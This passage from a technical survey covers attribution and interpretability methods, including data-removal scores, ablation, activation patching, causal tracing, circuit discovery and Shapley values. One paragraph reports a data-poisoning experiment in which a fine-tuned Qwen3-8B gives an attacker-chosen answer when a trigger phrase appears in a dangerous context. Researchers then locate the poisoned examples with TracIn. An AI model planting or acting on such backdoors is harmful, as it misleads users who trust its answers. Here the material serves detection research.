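A τ of 0.408 means the loss and the logit order about 70% of pairs the same way. They can disagree because the loss also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a model has only two classes and gives a picture of a shirt a logit of 2 for "shirt" and 1 for "coat". A change in training raises these to 2.5 and 2. The logit for "shirt" has improved, but its probability has fallen from 0.73 to 0.62, so the loss is worse.

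Some changes of measure don't matter. The loss and the log-odds of the correct class both depend only on that class's probability, and one always falls when the other rises. So after a change of sign they rank the examples identically, and the experiment gave a τ of exactly 1.

The most striking value, 0.043, needs careful interpretation. One update on an example changes the model to fit that example alone, whereas re-optimisation lets the rest of the data counteract the change, so it makes sense that the rankings differ. But the re-optimisation score here is the response to an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, not the result of a second full training run. The two rankings also agree more at the top than τ suggests, with a 38% overlap between their top 5% of examples, compared with 5% expected by chance.

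Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The behaviours and training processes gave similar results, but the agreement between removing data and giving it extra weight fell to almost zero (−0.052 and 0.060 for two sizes of weight). They re-optimised this network locally, starting from the trained model, and its loss no longer has a single lowest point. The low agreement might therefore come from the optimisation as well as from the difference between the two interventions.

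They also tested whether the choice of behaviour matters for a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. Of these, 500 were poisoned, with a trigger phrase in a dangerous context and a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Another 500 had the trigger in a harmless context and kept the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the prompts that combined the trigger with the dangerous context.

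The researchers then looked for the poisoned examples with TracIn, a gradient-based method. When they measured the answer's logit, 84% of the 500 top-ranked examples were poisoned. The share fell to 50% when they measured the loss over the whole response, and to 11% when they used only the explanation, which the poisoning had left intact. Removing the 500 examples ranked highest by the logit and retraining reduced the attack's success to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the 500 poisoned examples. With a well-chosen behaviour to measure, TracIn therefore found nearly all of the data that mattered, even though about 80 poisoned examples remained.

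### Removing whole groups

People often want to know the effect of a group of examples, such as one artist's pictures or all the text from one website. The same definition works for groups. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) defines a group's effect as the test loss after training without it, minus the test loss after training on everything. Measuring this for a group chosen in advance takes one extra training run per seed. Finding the most influential group of a given size is much harder, because there are far too many possible groups to test each one.

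A common shortcut is to score each example separately and add up the scores. Tailor and colleagues point out that this ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates repeatedly. The sum can also understate the combined effect of near-duplicates, as with A and B in the three-element example, whose scores add up to 0.

Removing a large group also shortens training. Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT2-small on all 232,585 passages of their corpus, then retrained it without the passages that LoRIF ranked highest or lowest for each of ten test passages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. Removing the top 128 passages raised perplexity by 0.87 on average, and removing the top quarter raised it by 13.1. But they kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so removing a quarter of the passages also meant about a quarter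 fewer updates, which could explain part of the rise.

Comparing groups of equal size avoids this problem because removing either group shortens training by the same amount. Removing the bottom quarter lowered perplexity by 4.2. The gap of about 17 points between the two removals must therefore come from which passages were removed, though its exact size is uncertain because there were only ten test passages.

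### Imitating the retrained model by unlearning

If there are many groups, even one retraining run for each may be too much. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, start from the model trained on everything and use machine unlearning, a short extra round of training that tries to undo the influence of chosen data. They apply it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The score of group k for a generated image x is

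score_k(x) = ELBO(x; full model) − ELBO(x; model without k).

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to an image. A positive score means that, by this measure, the image is less likely under the model without the group. The score is defined the same way whether the second model comes from retraining or from unlearning, so the researchers could check one method against the other.

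The unlearning aims to leave the model's predictions unchanged on images outside the group. On noisy versions of images from the group, the model is trained to predict the noise that would be there if the underlying picture were one of the remaining images, with more weight on those that could plausibly have produced the noisy version. For example, a model unlearning horses is trained to turn a noisy horse into something like the most similar remaining images.

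Models that take written prompts need a different approach, because removing an art style also removes the prompts that describe it. Murata and colleagues keep the content of each such prompt but replace its style description with that of a remaining style, favouring similar styles. They then train the model to respond to the old prompt as the original model would respond to the edited one.

In a test on CIFAR-10, researchers trained one model on all ten classes and then ten more, each with a different class left out. Unlearning identified the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images. DAS, a gradient-based method, did so for 71.6%, a difference of only about 22 images, and simple visual similarity did so for 66.2%. Unlearning's advantage over DAS is mostly speed, since it took about 2 hours in all, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

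The rest of the ranking was much less accurate, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.265 across all ten classes. Because the researchers retrained only one model per class, some of the disagreement could be noise from the random seed, especially among classes with little influence. The result also depends on the unlearning method, since agreement on the top class fell to 61.9% when the researchers replaced the part that makes the model forget with an established alternative.

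The art-style experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 60 styles, and compared the scores of 16 of them on 320 images. Unlearning identified the same most influential style as retraining 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% for chance. Retraining here meant fine-tuning the same public model again without the style, which would not remove anything that model had already learned about the style from its original data. The scores therefore describe only the influence of the fine-tuning images, and an artist asking about compensation would also want to know the influence of the original data.

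### Learners that gather their own data

All of these experiments assume that removing some data would not have changed the rest. This assumption fails when a model's behaviour determines what it learns from next, as in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Removing an early experience can then change which later experiences occur.

Rege distinguishes two ways to measure the effect. In replay, the learner ignores one experience but still trains on the same later data from the log. In recollection, the learner ignores the experience, then acts again and gathers new data. The two measures agree for a fixed dataset, but for an adaptive learner they can even have opposite signs. Suppose an experience misleads the learner slightly, which lowers its score by 1 point, but also leads it to try something new. The lesson it learns from this raises its score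 by 3 points, for a net gain of 2. In replay, the lesson is still in the log, so the learner gains 3 points without the experience, and the experience appears harmful. In recollection, the learner never tries the new thing and gains nothing, so the experience added 2 points.

Rege proves that such a reversal can occur in a two-round bandit, a problem in which a learner chooses twice between options with unknown rewards. He explains that the learner picks the worse option, receives nothing and so moves towards the better one. This doesn't fit the update rule in his example, which leaves the learner unchanged after a reward of zero. The reversal can still occur under that rule, for instance when the first choice earns a reward and the learning rate is high.

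A second theorem shows that an investigator cannot always work out the effect under recollection from replay alone, even if she knows the probability of every possible sequence of later data and how the altered learner would respond to each one. She would also need to know how the alteration changes those probabilities.

She can sometimes get this from the log. If the learner affects later data only by choosing actions, and she knows how its choices depend on its state, she can give more weight to the logged sequences that the altered learner would have been more likely to produce. This works only if the original learner had some chance of producing every sequence that the altered one could. It fails if the learner also affects, in some unknown way, which situations it encounters. For example, a recommendation system's suggestions might change who visits the site.

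Replay may be accurate enough when the learning rate is small. Rege shows that if the learner also keeps some minimum probability of choosing each option, the gap between the two measures shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the bound on the gap to a quarter. These mathematical results are about simplified learners and don't establish how large the gap is when a company trains a language model on its own outputs.

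## How are a model's internal parts switched off or swapped?

Removing an internal component takes much less work than removing a training example, because the model doesn't need retraining. The investigator runs the model on an ordinary input, overwrites the component's activation when the computation reaches it, and lets the later layers continue from the new value. As with an input feature, she has to choose a replacement. Nobody can tell by looking whether a replacement activation is plausible, because it is a long list of numbers, whereas a grey square on a photograph is obviously odd.

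### What to put in place of an activation

Let A(x) be the activation of component A on input x, and let M(x; a) be the model's output on x when the investigator sets that activation to a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several ways of choosing a, including these four:

| Method | Output of the ablated model | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; 0) | Later layers treat zero as neutral |
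| Mean ablation | M(x; E[A(X′)]) | Later layers treat the average activation as neutral |
| Resample ablation | M(x; A(X′)) | An activation from an unrelated input does no harm beyond removing information about x |
| Optimal ablation | M(x; a*) | The least harmful constant shows what the model really loses |

Here X′ is another input drawn at random, and E is the average over such inputs. The constant a* is the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))], where the loss L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the original one. This constant has no exact formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

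Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed vector (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*).

Setting a component's output to zero, called zero ablation, removes more than its information about the input. If a head's output is usually close to 5, later layers may depend on that value, and a zero could disrupt them on every input. For this reason, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, prefer to replace the output with its mean over a set of reference inputs. They report that zero ablation gave noisy results. Using the mean removes information that varies across the reference inputs but keeps what they have in common. If every reference sentence repeats a name, for example, the average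 activation may still indicate that a name is repeated.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. Deletion is the loss of information about the input x, which is what an importance score should measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat x like a different input or be so inconsistent with the other activations that later layers receive values that never occurred in training.

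Zero and mean ablation can make a component look important simply because of the replacement value they use. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half, and the later layers output its square. The model's output is then always 1, whatever the component's sign. Resampling leaves the output at 1, and so does the optimal constant, which can be either −1 or +1. But zero and mean ablation both set the activation to 0, which the component never produces, and the output falls to 0.

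Optimal ablation can never give a higher expected loss than the other three methods. Each of them uses a value chosen independently of the input x, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for various constants. That average can't be lower than the loss for the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses.

### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson tested the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They also tried counterfactual ablation, which copies the activation from the same sentence with different names. This introduces few contradictions because most of the sentence stays the same, but someone has to write matched sentences for each task.

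| Method | Loss compared with optimal ablation (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

The typical component therefore looks nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. The ranking changes too, and with a rank correlation of 0.590, the most important components under zero ablation could differ a good deal from those under counterfactual ablation.

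Optimal ablation gives low losses by definition, so they aren't evidence that the method is right. Its close agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, because counterfactual ablation avoids contradictions in a different way. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can hide a component's importance. The investigator fits the constant on the task's own sentences, so the constant can preserve any signal the model needs for all of them. Ablating a component that always signals "a name is repeated here" would not increase the loss, even if the model could not do the task without that signal.

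### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching, the three-run procedure from the earlier France and Italy example, takes its replacement from one particular run instead of an average. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, use two prompts about landmarks. With invented numbers, and the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" as the output measure, the procedure is:

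1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in". The logit difference is −4.
3. Patched run: give it the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one position in the text, with its value from the clean run. The logit difference is now 2.
4. Divide the recovery by the gap between the first two runs:

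normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effect is below 0 if the patch pushes the output further towards Rome, and above 1 if it pushes the output past the clean value. Researchers repeat the patch for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

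The scores depend heavily on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here name a landmark and ask where it is, so a head that detects the request for a location may have the same activation in both runs. Patching that head would then change nothing, and it would score 0 even if the model couldn't answer without it. The tokens in the two prompts also have to be matched up. Lincroft and colleagues mention that one version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the investigator must decide which position in one prompt corresponds to which in the other.

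A high score can be misleading as well. Patching the whole residual stream at the last layer and last position always gives an effect of 1, because the model reads its answer from there. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn more generally that a component can look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones. To look for the source of an ability, they compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copy one component's parameters, rather than its activation, from the trained model into the base model and measure how much of the trained model's internal state this reproduces. The components that scored well were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on their outputs.

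### Corrupting one part or restoring one part

The investigator can also patch in the opposite direction, by overwriting one activation in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run. If the behaviour disappears, that activation was necessary. Restoring one clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and only components A and B matter.

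If either part alone is enough to produce the output, corrupting one at a time doesn't change it, just as removing A or B alone didn't in the earlier three-element example. But restoring either part in the corrupted run brings the output back to 6, so the investigator finds both.

If the model needs both A and B, the results are reversed. Corrupting either one reduces the output to 0, so both look necessary. Restoring only one leaves the output at 0 because the other is still corrupted.

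The components may also form a chain, in which A sends its result to B and only B affects the output directly. Every test then gives the maximum effect. The table shows the effect of patching A as a share of the gap of 6, and patching B gives the same results.

| Arrangement | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 |
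| A feeds B | 1 | 1 |

Running both tests is therefore worthwhile. But even with both results, an investigator can't tell which component in a chain produces the answer and which only passes it on. The restored activation is also "sufficient" only in combination with everything the corrupted run still does properly.

### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls facts by restoring internal activations to their original values. They called the method causal tracing and applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

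They started with prompts the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", followed by "Seattle". For the corrupted run they didn't write a second prompt. Instead, they added random noise to the numbers that encode the words "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the encodings themselves. They then ran the noisy prompt again and restored a single internal state, at one layer and one word position. If P is the probability of the right answer,

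total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted),

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. The effect at this early site was the new finding. Restoring states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

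Meng and colleagues next restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the subject, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. To check whether early states worked through later MLPs, they again restored a state but held the MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, whereas restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This pattern did not appear when they held attention to its corrupted values instead.

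From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. The averages fit this account, but restoration finds states that are sufficient, so the model could have a second route to the same fact. The researchers then changed facts by editing a middle MLP layer, though whether tracing shows where to edit is a separate question.

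The noise is another weak point, because it only partly hides the subject and creates encodings that no real word has. Li and Janson repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject's encoding with a fitted constant. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% with noise.

The map also became sharper. When Li and Janson restored five neighbouring attention layers at the last token, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7%. This drop is more convincing than the higher peak, because the constants were fitted to make recovery as large as possible, which favours a higher peak and works against a drop.

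### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues studied a task they called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the output as the logit for Mary (the indirect object) minus the logit for John (the subject). Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

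*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The gap is probably there because accuracy requires the right name to score higher than every other word, while the logit difference compares only the two names.

Ordinary patching would not have been enough to work out how the heads cooperate, because of the problem with chains. A head can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes:

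1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, which can be the final logits or an input to another head.
3. Run the original sentence with the sender's activation from the copy, but hold the other heads at their original values, so that the change reaches the receiver without passing through them.
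4. Give the receiver this altered input, let everything after it respond normally, and record the change in the logit difference.

This is the corrupting direction, applied to a connection instead of a whole component. They began at the output and worked backwards.

With the logits as the receiver, patching three late heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads attended mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads copy whatever they attend to by simulating perfect attention to various names. The name was among each head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name mover heads. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads make the model's prediction less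 confident, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

They then asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. A head's attention depends on how a query, computed at the current position, compares with a key at each earlier one. They used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These heads normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads.

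One step further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, while others attend to the word after the first "John" and rely on earlier heads that record which word came before. Path patching alone couldn't show what information these heads pass on, so the researchers changed one piece of information at a time. When they patched in activations from sentences that signalled a different position for the first "John", the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but not its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than the name itself.

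The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including a class of backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Its main steps are to detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the remaining name. This suggests that repeating both names would mislead the model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra mention of John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

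The circuit covers only attention heads. In early tests, the researchers could remove any single MLP except the first without much harm, but the model failed when they removed all the later ones together. The task therefore depends on the later MLPs, even though removing them one at a time doesn't reveal it.

### Searching edge by edge

Finding this circuit by hand took many separate experiments. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates part of the work. It treats the model as a network of edges, each of which carries one component's output to another component's input. As Li and Janson describe it, the algorithm starts with every edge in place and goes through them one by one, ablating each and measuring how much the loss rises. If the rise is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays out for the rest of the search, and otherwise it goes back in. The edges left at the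 end form the circuit. If either of two edges is enough on its own, the algorithm removes the one it tests first, because the second still works, and then keeps the second. It therefore finds only one of the two, and the search order determines which.

The result also depends on the type of ablation. Li and Janson used their own search method to compare circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task. With optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the best loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. ACDC can't easily use optimal ablation, because the constants would need refitting for every candidate circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that finding a circuit doesn't make the model faster, because the ablated parts still run. Their method deletes whole heads and MLPs rather than single edges, and it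 removed up to 82.77% of a model's parameters.

### When patched activations leave the natural range

Every method in this section can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, both lie on the disc's edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

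Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the numbers being swapped. They also tested three common methods on trained networks, and each produced altered activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

Moving internal values outside their natural range can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, changing them from (3, 1) to (4, 0) doesn't affect anything the model computes afterwards. More generally, if the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. The same change could still mislead someone studying how the layer uses each number separately, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

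The harmful case is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four input numbers, h₁ to h₄, and three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network outputs "A" if the sum of the units' outputs is above zero. The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on the natural inputs.

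To turn a B input into an A, an investigator adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's input rises from −1 to 0.5. The other two units remain at zero. The network now outputs "A", but through a unit that no natural A input activates. Adding the same difference to the example's other B input, (0, 0, 1, 1), also produces "A", but through the first unit, which natural A inputs do activate. The investigator can't tell from the output alone which unit produced it.

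A patch can also look safe in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, but they caution that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

### Planting pathways to see what the tests miss

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, dealt with this by adding hidden pathways of their own to four language models, and ran 1,405,500 interventions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

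Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·h − b),

where h is an internal state of the model, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value that u·h reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. After each intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and check whether the answer changed. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

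Liu and Chen found that unusual activations at the place where the investigator intervenes did not reliably reveal successes produced by the wrong mechanism. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success looks more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. Two distance measures, one based on the nearest natural activation and one on the local shape of the natural activations, scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 on the other task. On the pronoun task, the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

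Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was often enough to set off a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer needed a larger one. This may partly be because they adjusted each planted unit so that a modest overshoot would shift the logit difference by about 3. Natural hidden pathways might be less sensitive, but the result still shows that a small push isn't necessarily safe.

Their own test records the activation range of each MLP neuron in layers after the intervention, using natural inputs that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with each of these neurons confined to its range and measures how much the logit difference falls. The score is this drop divided by the typical logit difference on natural inputs. For example, if the typical difference is 4 and confining the neurons reduces the difference from 5 to 0.5, the score is 4.5 / 4, or about 1.1.

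The test achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. This was an easy case, because confining neurons to their ranges nearly switches such pathways off. In a harder version, Liu and Chen spread each pathway over 128 neurons that all stayed within their ranges, so that only the combination was unnatural. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but to only 0.48 for Qwen on the pronoun task.

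Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to find the planted pathways. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in activation space so that swapping the activation's value along it changes the answer as intended. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, they supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural later activations reduced this share of successes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

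Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied their test to the unmodified models and added the name task. They counted a success as suspicious if its score was above 1. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions were suspicious in any model or task, and none from ordinary activation patching were. They then made DAS's search harder by excluding the direction it had originally found and the direction along which activations varied most. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes were suspicious.

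Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All came from interventions at the last token of the prompt, where ordinary patches produced none. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because there is no planted pathway to switch off and later layers may respond to the restriction in ways that exaggerate the loss.

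In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold identified 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons took values outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. Unnatural combinations could therefore be common in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, despite the counts of zero.

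## How are many perturbations combined into one score per element?

In the three-element example, removing one element at a time gave A and B each a score of zero, although the output depends heavily on having at least one of them. To find out what A does, the investigator also has to look at subsets in which B is missing. She can then average the changes that A makes across many subsets, or fit a simple formula that predicts the model's output for any subset. The two approaches come from different fields, but with the right weights they produce the same scores.

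### Averaging over orders: the Shapley value

Elements can be added one at a time, starting with none in place. An element's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that element is added, averaged over all possible orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised this measure in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Three elements can be added in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 6. In the other three, B has already added the 6, so A adds nothing. A's average contribution, its Shapley value, is therefore 3, and so is B's. C always adds 2. The scores 3, 3 and 2 add up to 8, the full output.

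Many orders put the same elements before i, so the average can also run over subsets:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of elements, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every subset S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the elements of S come before i. For A, this share is ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for {B}, ⅙ for {C} and ⅓ for {B, C}. A's gains in the four cases are 6, 0, 6 and 0, so φ_A = 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3.

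People who favour the Shapley value usually point to four conditions, because no other score meets all of them:

- An element that never changes the output, whatever else is present, scores 0.
- Two elements with the same effect on every subset get the same score.
- If the output measure is the sum of two measures, an element's score is the sum of its scores on each.
- The scores add up to v(all) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

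Leave-one-out scores meet the first three conditions. In the example they fail only the last one, because they add up to 2 instead of 8. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) is therefore wrong to claim that leave-one-out scores violate the first three conditions and that those three are enough to single out the Shapley formula, apart from a constant multiplier. The case for the Shapley value over its rivals depends on how much the investigator cares about the scores adding up to the total.

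### Counting every subset once: the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value uses the same gains but gives each subset of the other elements equal weight:

b_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

A's four gains average (6 + 0 + 6 + 0) / 4 = 3. B also scores 3 and C scores 2, so here the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical.

Shapley and Banzhaf values differ once there are three interchangeable elements. Suppose the output is 6 if any one of A, B and C is present, and 0 otherwise. An element adds 6 only if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value is 2. Of the four subsets of the other two elements, an element adds 6 only to the empty one, so each Banzhaf value is 6 / 4 = 1.5. Each leave-one-out score is 0.

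| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B gives 6, C gives 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Total (output is 8) | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Any one of three gives 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Total (output is 6) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

The Banzhaf total can fall much further. With ten interchangeable elements, each Shapley value is 0.6, so the total is still 6. Each Banzhaf value is 6 / 512, or about 0.012, so the total is only about 0.12.

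In exchange, Banzhaf values have a property called 2-efficiency, which means that if the investigator merges two elements into one, the merged element's score is the sum of the two original scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that the Banzhaf value is the only score in its family with this property, and that the Shapley value is the only one whose scores always add up to the total.

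The difference matters if the scores decide who gets paid. Suppose two people supply the same fact, which is worth 6. Each gets 3 under either rule. One of them then submits a second copy under a false name. Each of the three copies now has a Shapley value of 2, so the cheat collects 4 and the honest supplier gets only 2. Under the Banzhaf rule each copy is worth 1.5, so the cheat still collects 3. But the honest supplier gets only 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 goes to nobody.

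The two averages also weight subset sizes differently. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each individual subset the same weight. Most subsets of a large collection contain about half its elements. With 1,000 elements, more than 99% of subsets have between 450 and 550 members. Banzhaf values would therefore be uninformative for a network that stops working when a quarter of its parts are missing, because the network would be broken for nearly every subset in the average.

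A weighted Banzhaf value avoids this by including each of the other elements with a chosen probability p instead of one half. Feldman and Zhang's random 70% subsets come close to using p = 0.7, which is why A's average effect was 1.8 in that setting. As p approaches 1, the score approaches the leave-one-out score.

### The same formula for features, data and filters

SHAP, Data Shapley and Neuron Shapley all use the Shapley formula and differ only in v(S). SHAP computes v(S) by drawing the missing features from data, so it has all the difficulties of choosing replacement values. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction.

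For Data Shapley, v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on three datasets that contained mislabelled examples, with a different type of model for each. They inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards, because an example with a wrong label should harm the model and so get a low score. Using Data Shapley scores, they found the mislabelled examples with fewer inspections than with leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was no better than random inspection for the other two models.

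An element can also be a whole data source. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centres by how much their patients' records helped to predict colon cancer, and Nottingham's score was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the full dataset, but patients in Nottingham with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the score. If so, Nottingham's records may still be accurate, because a low score means that the data did not help this type of model on this test set.

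In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the formula to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 convolutional filters. They used mean ablation and defined v(S) as the network's accuracy with only the filters in S working. Removing the ten filters with the highest scores reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

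So a few filters are critical and the scores identify them, but random removal is a weak baseline, because 20 filters picked at random from 17,216 have only about a 2% chance of including any of the top 20. Comparing against removal of the 20 filters with the highest leave-one-out scores would better test whether the averaging was worth the effort.

None of these studies computed the averages exactly. Even ten elements can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

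### Fitting a weighted sum instead

The other approach treats scoring as a prediction problem. The investigator looks for a linear surrogate, a formula that starts from a constant and adds one fixed amount for each element present:

u(S) = β_0 + Σ β_i, with i running over the elements in S.

She chooses the β's to make the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − u(S) ]²,

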